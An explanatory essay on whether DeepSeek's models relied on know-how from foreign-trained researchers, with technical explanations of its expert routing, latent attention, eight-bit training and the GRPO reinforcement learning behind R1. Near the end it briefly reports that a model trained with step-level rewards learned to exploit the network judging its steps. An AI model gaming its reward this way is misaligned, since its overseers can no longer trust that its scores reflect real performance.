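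Dai's internship work came closest to the design of DeepSeek's models. In a mixture of experts, a component called the router sends each token to one or a few of the expert networks. In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) found that routers kept changing which expert they sent a token to during training. With one existing method, 40.9% of tokens were still switching experts after a fifth of the training, and 15.4% after four fifths. Every switch wastes some training, because the expert that learned from a token is not the one that will finally handle it. The researchers therefore trained the router during the first tenth of a run and then froze it.

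They also had to stop the router from overloading a few experts. For this they added a penalty to the training objective, which in simplified form is:

penalty = α × sum over experts of [(expert's tokens − average) / average × expert's total score]

The score measures how well a token suits an expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An expert with twice the average number of tokens gets a factor of +1, which lowers its scores so that it receives fewer tokens. An expert with half the average gets −0.5, which raises its scores.

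At DeepSeek, Dai was the first author of *DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the company's own design. The design divides the experts into many smaller ones and reserves some for knowledge that every token needs. Neither idea appears in the method he had worked on at Microsoft. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a further departure from that method, a way to balance the experts without an added penalty. V3 also has almost 190 times as many parameters as the largest language model in the Microsoft experiments, which had about 3.6 billion.

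Dai must still have gained practical experience of how these models go wrong. But the main findings were published two years before DeepSeek's design, and the code was public. If Microsoft saved DeepSeek anything here, it was probably months of early experiments.

Shao and Gou are the clearest exception to the claim that the contacts came before large language models. In *ToRA* (September 2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues taught open models to solve mathematical problems by alternating between written reasoning and short programs. They asked GPT-4 for worked solutions, kept about 16,000 that reached the right answer, and trained Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama on them. They then had the trained models attempt each problem 64 times, kept the correct attempts, used a larger model to repair some of the failures, and trained again. A 34-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on the MATH problem set,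 compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 without programs.

Only five months later, Shao was first author of the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO. In *Zhihong Shao 邵智宏*, he describes its model, which had just seven billion parameters, as the first open one to pass 50% on MATH without tools. Both projects involved generating many answers and checking which were right, which Shao had practised at Microsoft with experienced colleagues. However, the Microsoft work doesn't seem to have depended on OpenAI's secrets. The base models were open, the team published its method, and its answers came from GPT-4, which any paying customer could use. Learning from those answers is distillation, which the test treats separately.

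Microsoft was OpenAI's closest partner, so its Beijing staff might have seen more than the public did. Weise, Metz and McCabe's unnamed sources said the company guarded against this by keeping researchers in China off the small teams with early access to GPT-4. Researchers at the laboratory's Vancouver branch, they said, could freely use the OpenAI systems they needed for advanced work. No such barrier is perfect, and some researchers who were due to move from Beijing to Vancouver could have kept in touch with old colleagues. Microsoft Research Asia has also advertised student projects on large language models that the two sites run together. None of the six DeepSeek researchers is known to have worked on one.

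The dates make a leak even less likely for the reasoning methods behind R1. Guo left Microsoft in May 2023 and Wu left in September 2023, but OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024. To bring o1's training method to Hangzhou, either man would have had to learn it while it was still an experiment inside OpenAI, and while he worked in a Microsoft office that was not allowed early access to GPT-4.

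The skills taught in Beijing may also have been only partly foreign. Microsoft owned the laboratory, but many of its ideas originated in Beijing, often in papers with Chinese students as first authors. Some of those ideas then spread from China to America. MacroPolo notes that Jianfeng Gao, who led the laboratory's language research from 2000 to 2005, later ran Microsoft's Deep Learning Group, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites Gao's work. The laboratory had been running for almost two decades when Guo arrived in 2017, and what he learned there may have come as much from Beijing as from America.

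Even so, people who had trained in America helped to build Microsoft's laboratory, and they taught others by working beside them for years. In Collins's account, unwritten skills usually spread this way. DeepSeek therefore cannot serve as an example of a team that learned to do research without any help from people with foreign experience. We do not know whether China could have produced such researchers without Microsoft, because the laboratory was already there when they were students. The case against the necessity claim is much stronger for the recent secrets of frontier labs. Nobody has identified a contact through which DeepSeek's core staff could have learned these secrets in China. A defender of the claim would need to find such a contact or show that someone brought the secrets from abroad.

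## Returnees and domestic graduates at other Chinese labs

Microsoft's Beijing lab trained people for the whole Chinese industry, and several of DeepSeek's competitors have also hired leaders directly from American companies. If those competitors built clearly better models than DeepSeek, that would suggest experienced recruits give a lab a large advantage. If labs whose leaders trained in China do about as well, the advantage is probably modest or easy to offset.

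### Who leads the labs

The table compares six of the main competitors. Most of the details about their businesses come from *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI.

| Lab | Founder or research head | Training | Earlier work at an American company | Business and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, founder | First degree at Tsinghua; doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Internships at Google and Facebook | Start-up; rents computing and is arranging its own data centres |
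| Z.ai | Tang Jie, co-founder | Doctorate at Tsinghua; visits to American universities | None | Start-up; 73.7% of 2025 revenue came from models run on customers' own systems |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Lin Junyang, technical lead until early 2026 | Master's degree at Peking University | None | E-commerce and cloud company with its own data centres |
| ByteDance (Seed) | Wu Yonghui, head of basic research from 2025 | Doctorate at the University of California, Riverside | About 17 years at Google | Owner of TikTok, with its own data centres |
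| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, head of the foundation model department | First degree at Tsinghua; doctorate at Princeton | Researcher at OpenAI | Games and messaging company with its own data centres |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, founder | Doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | None | Start-up; about 70% of revenue came from consumer products |

Three of the six people have American doctorates and the other three earned their highest degrees in China, but the labs' results do not follow that split. In April 2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had roughly equal results, though only Moonshot's founder had trained in America.

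Moonshot then moved ahead with Kimi K3, which it introduced in mid-July 2026 and, according to a profile of Yang by the business magazine Caixin (2026), released openly on 26 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for the largest version of V4. A magazine profile, *Yang Zhilin* (2026), calls it the most advanced open-weight model yet from China. Its release set off a fall in AI and chip shares much like the one that followed R1. This fits the speed claim, since a lab led by a returnee reached this level first. But training a much larger model usually takes more computation, so Moonshot may have moved ahead because it had more money.

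Yang is also a doubtful example of someone who brought frontier secrets home. At Carnegie Mellon he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the best-known people in the field (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). One introduced Transformer-XL, which lets a language model draw on text from before the passage it is processing. This work may well have helped Moonshot, whose early products were known for handling very long documents, but the paper was public. Yang finished his doctorate in 2019, a year before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, so his time in America predated most of the unpublished know-how behind today's models. Combs (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says*, reports that he could have stayed to work in American industry.

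Wu Yonghui and Yao Shunyu are much better candidates, because either could have brought recent know-how that was not in any paper. Wu led the project that moved Google Translate to neural networks in 2016, and was a vice-president at Google DeepMind while it was developing Gemini. Yao did research at OpenAI, mainly on agents, before moving to Tencent in 2025. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* names him with Yang as one of the returnees already leading AI development in China. However, news of Wu's move came out a month after R1's release, and Yao moved later still. They may have helped their new employers catch up, but they cannot explain how Chinese labs first got close to the frontier.

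The comparison also depends on which person represents each lab. Alibaba's Lin had no foreign training, but he worked under Zhou Jingren, who has a doctorate from Columbia and spent more than ten years at Microsoft in America before joining Alibaba in 2015. If the table listed Zhou instead of Lin, Qwen would count as led by a returnee. Tang is also hard to classify. He earned his doctorate at Tsinghua and built his career there, but he visited American universities, so strictly speaking he is not domestically trained.

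### Why six labs cannot settle it

Even with an agreed classification, there would be too few labs to separate the effect of experienced staff from other differences between them. ByteDance and Alibaba own large data centres, where start-ups can rent computing. The companies also have different aims. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on language models and products built on them, while ByteDance and Alibaba were also recruiting for robotics and wearable devices. If ByteDance's best model beat MiniMax's, the reason could be Wu Yonghui's years at Google, ByteDance's chips or the size of its staff.

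A better comparison would look at whole teams, and the job advertisements give some idea of whom the labs want. On average, the Chinese labs asked for a minimum of 1.6 years of experience and the American labs for 5.5. Among only the advertisements that stated a requirement, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, still well below the American one. Nearly 20% of the engineering posts at the Chinese labs were for students about to graduate. ByteDance's Top Seed programme recruits current students and recent graduates.

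DeepSeek's preference for beginners is therefore common in China. Some of the reasons have little to do with know-how. China's government presses universities to find jobs for their graduates through campus recruitment, whereas American employers who screen out experienced applicants may be breaking the law. But a lab that hires many new graduates has to teach them most of what they need, so somebody at these labs must already know how to build the models. The advertisements do not show whether those people learned this at a foreign company such as Google or in China.

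### More researchers in China, few departures from America

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, found that the share of elite AI researchers working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%. Yet when Sheehan and Zhuang, also at Carnegie, traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019, they found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Only ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

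Both studies define elite researchers as people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. For the 2025 figures, Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors from their first degrees to their current jobs. They used the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview, the website where the conference receives papers (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI tools processed the records and people checked the results. Using histories that researchers wrote themselves should avoid many of the errors caused by shared names. Sheehan and Zhuang used personal websites and LinkedIn, which was practical because they traced only 100 people.

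The two results are compatible because the studies follow different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 people were already established in America in 2019. Ma and Yang looked at everyone who had a paper accepted in 2025, including people who were still at school in 2019. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so most of the recent authors must be new. If most of the newcomers studied in China and stayed there, China's share rises even if nobody leaves America.

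We can calculate how much of the change came from people staying by splitting China's share into how many of the world's elite researchers took their first degree in China and how many of those now work there.

Chinese graduates working in China, as a share of all elite researchers = share with a Chinese first degree × share of these who work in China

2022: 46% × 57% = 26%

2025: 57% × 69% = 39%

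If China's share of graduates had grown but the proportion of them working in China had not, the result for 2025 would have been 57% × 57%, or about 32%. So roughly half of the 13-point rise came from China's growing share of graduates, and half from a larger proportion of them working in China. Ma and Yang attribute the increase in graduates working in China to the country's booming AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Ma named DeepSeek and Moonshot among the companies that had built up this industry.

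Carnegie's net migration figures for 2025, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, seem to count everyone who has moved over the years, not just those who moved in 2025. About 57% of the roughly 10,000 authors in the study had a first degree from China and 41% worked there, a difference of about 1,600 people, which is close to the reported loss. The United States still benefits greatly from Chinese universities. A separate analysis by *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from China, according to a Phoenix News (2026) summary of an article by Ma.

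Sheehan and Zhuang's sample had 100 people, so the true share still at American institutions could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Their notes define the group by where an institution has its headquarters. Taken literally, this definition would count someone who worked at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory throughout as having stayed at an American institution, although the article treats the group as people living in America.

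Journalists have meanwhile reported a wave of researchers going home (for example, Liu 2026, *The returnees*). The number of returnees can grow even while most of their colleagues stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees were also unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. If one person can bring know-how to a lab and a professor can train dozens of students, ten may be enough to matter. The small number of returnees counts against the idea that Chinese labs had to recruit many experienced people, but not against the idea that each lab needed one.

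The Carnegie counts also omit much that bears on frontier know-how. A researcher with a first degree from China may have trained abroad afterwards. Yang Zhilin, for example, would count as a Chinese graduate working in China, just like a colleague who had never left. The counts are also limited to people who publish at the conference, and the engineers who know a frontier lab's unpublished methods may be the least likely to appear there, because their employers no longer allow them to write about their work. Google was the most common employer of these elite researchers in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. That change may partly reflect American companies publishing less, so it could exaggerate how far the most valuable know-how has moved to China.

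### Who is moving between Chinese labs

People now carry know-how from one Chinese company to another, whatever route it took into China. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which draws on the Chinese news outlets Tech Planet and Jiemian, reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in about a year. Roughly 30 went to Tencent, mostly to work on computing infrastructure, data engineering and images. Feng Jiashi, who had led basic research on vision at ByteDance, took charge of Tencent's team for models that handle several kinds of data. A smaller group joined Alibaba to work on training infrastructure and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

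Experience is hard to replace in much of this work. Thirty people from the same team could also bring shared habits that no single recruit would know, and could fill gaps in one another's memory.

DeepSeek has also lost people. Daya Guo reportedly left for ByteDance. Luo Fuli, who had worked on V2, announced in November 2025 that she was joining the phone and car maker Xiaomi, where she took charge of language models. Several other core researchers had left by the time DeepSeek took outside investment in 2026.

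Allen, a partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent, gave a different impression. He told Tech Planet that DeepSeek and Moonshot had much more stable staffs than the big companies, and that core researchers had rarely left DeepSeek until one recently left to start a business. That can't be quite right if the reports about Guo and Luo are correct. Allen may have been thinking of the past few months, or comparing DeepSeek with ByteDance, where many more people have left.

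Employers pay for this experience. Specialists with three to five years at Seed, DeepSeek or Moonshot routinely get 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year or more in cash and shares, according to recruiters Tech Planet interviewed. A competitor has to offer a senior DeepSeek researcher at least 20 million. Companies now want graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading lab and saw a project through from start to finish. This is better evidence for the value of know-how than Meta's offers in 2025, because employers are asking for a particular kind of experience as well as ability. But the leading labs chose those graduates for their ability, so their pay reflects both ability and experience.

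### Did the receiving labs improve?

If experienced people make a large difference, the labs that hired them should have started to catch up faster. The most suggestive case is Xiaomi, a company new to language models that hired Luo, one of V2's developers. It released a small open model with seven billion parameters in April 2025 and one with 309 billion in December. However, the larger model came out only about a month after Luo's announcement. She may have advised the team before then, but Xiaomi must have started the project earlier, and it could also use the papers and code that DeepSeek had published.

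Too many things changed at Tencent at once to separate their effects. Besides the engineers from ByteDance, it had Yao from OpenAI, and in late July 2026 it merged its language and multimodal units into one department under him. In November its chief research scientist resigned after less than nine months, and the former head of the multimodal unit was preparing to leave. A better model from Tencent could be due to Yao, the ByteDance group, the merger or a larger budget, while a disappointing one might only mean that the reorganization had been disruptive.

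A fair test would need a comparison group like the one Moser and colleagues had for the émigré chemists, and would have to run for at least a year after the hiring so that the recruits could affect a full training run. Similar labs that hired nobody are hard to find. Allen estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to train large models from scratch, and they hire from one another constantly. Labs with ambitious plans are also more likely to recruit aggressively, so they might have improved faster even without the new hires. And a company keeps its know-how when an engineer leaves, so moves between labs could narrow the gaps between them without changing which lab was ahead.

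Similar results at different labs could come from people changing jobs, but the labs could also have converged by studying one another's work. Chinese labs publish a great deal about their models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all released weights.

The moves do weaken the evidence that the other labs provide against the claim that know-how must travel with people. Suppose that DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model without foreign help, and that Guo then taught the method to colleagues at ByteDance. ByteDance's success would be an example of know-how travelling with a person, though from Hangzhou rather than San Francisco, and not a second independent discovery. Similar success at seven Chinese labs is therefore much weaker evidence against the claim than seven independent successes would be. If one lab learned something from a returnee, staff who changed labs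 could also have taken that know-how to labs that had never employed a returnee.

DeepSeek released R1 before most of these moves, so this does not support the necessity claim in R1's case. It does suggest that the first Chinese labs to approach the frontier are more informative about that claim than those that followed.

### Limits on foreign travel

China's government and DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, have behaved as though their researchers know things that the published papers and weights don't contain. In March 2025, two months after R1's release, The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially those in research and development, to stop them travelling abroad without approval. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* relayed the report. Nobody confirmed whether the company or the government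 had ordered this, or how many of about 130 employees it affected, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Earlier that month, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs against visiting the United States.

Broader limits followed in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies were requiring some top AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies to get approval before going abroad. China had long placed such limits on academics and managers of state-owned companies, but extending them to private companies was new, as Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) points out. Bloomberg's sources said the limits applied to founders, researchers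 and executives, but did not make clear how officials chose whom to restrict.

Rules that took effect on September 15 gave the government broader legal power to stop people from leaving the country. It can do so if it suspects them of breaking its controls on exports or on trade in technology and so putting Chinese industry or technology at risk, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), which cites the state-run newspaper *China Daily*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), summarizing the report, said that this was not a complete travel ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone under restrictions.

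These measures would make little sense if everything important about DeepSeek's models were already public. Anyone can download R1 and read how DeepSeek trained it, so holding a researcher's passport protects only what the researcher could add to the published material. That might be the kind of practical judgement Collins found in the Moscow physicists, or a plan for the next model, which DeepSeek could write down but has chosen to keep secret.

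The authorities may also have had reasons unrelated to either kind of know-how. They may have feared that an American company would hire China's best researchers, whose talent is valuable regardless of what they know. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they also worried the United States might detain a Chinese executive and use the case as leverage in negotiations. Officials were also concerned about losing whole companies. In April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

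Limits on travel also keep researchers from learning from people abroad. If Chinese officials thought their labs still depended heavily on such contact, keeping the best researchers away from foreign conferences and laboratories would be self-defeating. They seem to have decided that China now has more to lose than to gain from these trips. Internet UA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, quotes an explanation from Bloomberg's September report that much of China's AI elite developed its skills after ChatGPT appeared, mostly inside the country's technology giants and start-ups. Officials may be wrong about this, but they have better information than outsiders about what the labs' researchers know and where they learned it.

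The restrictions, which are meant to keep know-how in China, could still weaken the labs over time. Bloomberg expected that people with international ambitions would have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before they became important enough for the rules to apply. Fortune said that Chinese companies might find it harder to attract talent. Chinese researchers at OpenAI or Google are among those best placed to bring more know-how to China, but the possibility of needing permission to leave again could discourage them from taking jobs in Beijing.

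## What DeepSeek took from published work and what it worked out itself

DeepSeek's technical reports cite the earlier work behind each part of a model, so it is easier to trace what its researchers learned from publications than what they learned from other people. Citations don't record what an engineer might have heard from a former colleague at Microsoft, but the researchers could learn ideas already in print without anyone bringing them to Hangzhou.

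| Part | Earlier published work | What DeepSeek did | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Took it over | All |
| Llama-style details | Meta and others, by 2023 | Took them over | All |
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017–2021 | Adapted it: smaller experts, some of them shared | V2 |
| Latent attention | Simpler ways to save memory | Introduced it | V2 |
| Load balancing by adjustable bias | Methods that add a penalty | Introduced it | V3 |
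| Multi-token prediction | Researchers at Meta, 2024 | Adapted it: predicts tokens in order | V3 |
| Eight-bit training | Several groups | Adapted it: finer scaling, more exact sums | V3 |
| GRPO | OpenAI's PPO, 2017 | Adapted it: removed a second network | R1 |
| Muon training rule | Keller Jordan and colleagues, 2024; Moonshot, 2025 | Took it over | V4 |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance, 2025 | Adapted them: added a constraint for stability | V4 |
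| Compressed attention | DeepSeek's own work on V3.2 | Introduced it | V4 |

The line between what DeepSeek took from published work and what it worked out itself is debatable. Latent attention, for instance, uses a standard mathematical method of compressing data, and DeepSeek's contribution was to make that method work inside a language model.

### The design of V2 and V3

DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, a transformer with various published improvements. Jianlin Su and colleagues had devised one of these in China: rotary position encoding, which marks each token's place in a text. V2 and V3 are still transformers, but DeepSeek replaced much of what is inside each layer.

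Google researchers had developed mixtures of experts for language models. DeepSeek made the experts smaller and more numerous, which gives the router more ways to combine them. If a layer has 16 experts and sends each token to two of them, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into quarters and sending each token to eight of the 64 pieces takes about the same amount of computation but allows 4.4 billion combinations. V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 small experts in a layer, as well as to a shared expert that handles every token.

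V3 used a new method to keep the experts equally busy. The usual penalty can harm a model because it also changes the parameters that are learning language. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, V3 instead gives each expert a bias, a small number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step, the bias goes down slightly for overloaded experts and up slightly for underused ones. If a token scores 0.62 with an overloaded expert and 0.60 with an underused one, biases of −0.02 and +0.02 are enough to send it to the underused expert. The bias affects only this choice, and the network still uses the original scores to weight the experts' outputs when it combines them. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

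For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek started from a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. Gloeckle's team had it predict several future tokens at once through separate output layers. DeepSeek had the model make these predictions in order, so that each can draw on the ones before it. The extra predictions give the model more to learn from each passage, and DeepSeek can remove the added parts after training or use them to generate text faster.

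DeepSeek had to work out more of eight-bit training itself. Storing numbers in eight bits instead of 16 can roughly double the speed of the main calculations, but eight bits can represent only 256 values. The usual practice was to rescale a whole table of numbers so that the largest just fitted. One unusually large number could then make many of the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in groups, such as 128 at a time, so that a large number could affect only the others in its group.

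The engineers also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total when multiplying eight-bit numbers. In a test with two tables of random numbers, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. So after every 128 multiplications, they moved the partial sums to another part of the chip that could add them more precisely. They also kept sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists attention and the router among them. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training. Other groups had published on eight-bit training, but V3 was the first demonstration in such a large model.

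Running the experts on many machines also meant that, without a fix, V3's 2,048 chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek borrowed a published method for splitting up one stage of the calculation and built a new schedule around it, in which the chips worked on one batch of text while data from another was in transit. The schedule ran on training software that DeepSeek's engineers had written from scratch.

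Publications supplied most of the starting points, but DeepSeek had to find out by experiment which of thousands of published ideas would still work in a model as large as V3. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million and stated that this excluded all the earlier research and trial runs. Much of the team's judgement about what to leave out must have come from those runs. The history of V3 therefore fits the argument from practice better than the argument from publication. It gives little support to the necessity claim, because the new parts appeared first in DeepSeek's own papers and the old ones were public.

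### How latent attention saves memory

When a language model writes, each new token has to take account of all the earlier ones. In every layer, a set of "heads" does this in parallel, each looking for different connections. For every earlier token, a head needs a key, which it compares with the new token, and a value, which it passes on to the extent that the two match. Both are lists of numbers. Working them out again for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the model stores them. For each token and layer, ordinary attention stores:

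2 × number of heads × head size

The 2 is there because each head has both a key and a value. V2 has 128 heads of size 128, which would make 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. With 60 layers and two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 393 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of five 80-gigabyte chips.

Other designers had reduced this by making heads share keys and values. Llama 2 70B has eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each 128 numbers long, so it stores 2,048 numbers per token per layer. The disadvantage is that heads that share keys and values can't extract such different information from the text.

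DeepSeek left each head with its own keys and values but did not store them. The model compresses its description of a token, *h*, into a short list of 512 numbers, *c*, and each head can work out its key and value from that:

*c* = *Dh*

key = *Uc*, value = *Vc*

*D*, *U* and *V* are tables of numbers that the model learns in training. *D* is the same for all heads, and each head has its own *U* and *V*. The model stores only *c* in memory. This loses less than it may seem to, because in V2 all 32,768 numbers are computed from a description of only 5,120 numbers, so most were redundant.

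Working out thousands of keys from *c* at every step would waste the time that storing them was meant to save. A rearrangement avoids this. To compare the new token's query, *q*, with an old key, the head multiplies them together, and

*q* · (*Uc*) = (*U*ᵀ*q*) · *c*

where *U*ᵀ is *U* with its rows and columns exchanged. The head can therefore transform the one new query and compare it directly with every stored *c*. It never has to work out the old keys, and a similar rearrangement deals with the values.

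Rotary position encoding prevents this because it rotates each key by an amount that depends on the token's place in the text, so a single transformed query no longer works for all keys. DeepSeek added a separate key of 64 numbers that carries only the position and is the same for all heads. The model stores this key with *c*, which makes 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, about 57 times fewer than 32,768. The 100,000-token text now needs about 7 gigabytes.

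A DeepSeek team took months to get latent attention working. The know-how behind the discovery may have been tacit, but a competent outsider can learn the result from a few equations. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers from February 2025, nine months after V2's release, on bringing it to other companies' models.

### What V4 took from DeepSeek's rivals

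By 2026 DeepSeek was also borrowing from other Chinese labs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists three main upgrades, two of which build on rivals' work. One of those two is Muon, a rule for turning a network's errors into changes to its parameters. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, and Moonshot's researchers reported in February 2025 that it worked for large language models. DeepSeek adopted Muon because it made training faster and more stable.

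Hyper-connections came from ByteDance. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the signal it received, so information can pass through dozens of layers without getting lost. ByteDance's researchers widened the signal into several parallel streams, *X*, and let the network learn how to mix them:

next *X* = *BX* + *C* × layer(*AX*)

Here *A* blends the streams into an input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output among them, and *B* mixes the streams. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because *B*'s effect compounds. If *B* made the signal 10% stronger in each layer, the signal would be about 300 times stronger after 60 layers.

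DeepSeek's remedy was to require that *B* contain no negative numbers and that every row and column add up to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot make the signal grow. To meet the requirement, the model rescales the rows and columns of *B* in turn, 20 times. Zhenda Xie, one of the former Microsoft interns, was the first author of the paper on this method. Other researchers soon modified the method. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper that replaces DeepSeek's constraint with another.

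V4 also borrows smaller ideas. In its first few layers, a fixed rule assigns tokens to experts, an idea from a 2021 paper. This keeps the assignments from changing during training, a problem that Damai Dai had studied in routers at Microsoft. The last stage of training combines several specialist models, all DeepSeek's own, using a method that the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab had described in 2025.

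The third main upgrade, a new kind of attention, was DeepSeek's own. Latent attention had shrunk the record of each token, and V4 goes further by merging the records of neighbouring tokens. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 10% of the memory V3.2 would need and 27% of the calculation for each new token.

Such borrowing helps explain why the Chinese labs' models perform so similarly, since anyone could read about ByteDance's hyper-connections and Moonshot's results with Muon. But reading about hyper-connections wasn't enough for DeepSeek, because the published version failed in the deep networks where DeepSeek wanted to use it.

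### What o1 gave away

R1 is the clearest case of DeepSeek having to work something out for itself, because OpenAI published o1's scores in September 2024 but not its method. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more time to think before answering. It did not publish the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

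Even without a method, it helps to know that something is possible. A lab might think there is a 20% chance that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning, and that if it can, any serious attempt has a 30% chance of success. The first attempt therefore has a 6% chance. After three failures, the lab should suspect that the approach is hopeless and lower its estimate for the next attempt to about 2%. A lab that has seen o1, and so is sure the approach works, would still give the next attempt a 30% chance and carry on.

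DeepSeek had failures of this kind. Its researchers first tried reinforcement learning on a model with seven billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer, and neither improved much on AIME, the competition the team used to judge progress. The approach worked only when the team used models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. If the failures came after September 2024, o1 was a good reason to try again with larger models.

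However, DeepSeek was working in this direction before o1 appeared. It had published GRPO, the algorithm it used to train R1, in February 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model Alibaba released in August 2024. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. It is unclear from the paper whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch or ran it later on a model released before then. If the experiment came first, OpenAI confirmed a direction DeepSeek had already found promising.

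Either way, this kind of help does not support the claim that know-how must travel with people, because anyone could read OpenAI's announcement. It does make R1 weaker evidence that DeepSeek could have developed such a model first, because OpenAI had already taken the risk of spending heavily on an approach that might have failed.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's researchers first built R1-Zero, which learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. They gave V3's base model problems with answers that a program could check. For mathematics, a correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. For programming, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The model also got credit for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but no one graded the reasoning itself.

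GRPO turns these rewards into lessons by comparing several answers to the same problem. Each answer gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the others less likely. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only about +0.6, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more than a routine one. When all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing.

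PPO, an older algorithm from OpenAI, needs a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. That estimate is especially hard to make when the model may later correct a mistake and start again. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems with a smaller model. PPO did much worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO therefore saved memory and tuning, but a lab without it could probably still have trained a reasoning model.

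R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers to each problem. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model also wrote longer answers and checked its work more. Words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare until about step 8,000 and then suddenly became common. Some of the late progress depended on the researchers' decision to double the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, when both the score and the typical length jumped.

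R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so the team built R1 in four stages. They first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, then trained it on about 800,000 selected answers, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME but was far better at following instructions.

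DeepSeek's researchers also described two methods that did not work for them. One was to reward each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. They found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that judged the steps. The other was tree search, which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to choose moves in the board game Go. A language model has vastly more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a network good enough to guide the search.

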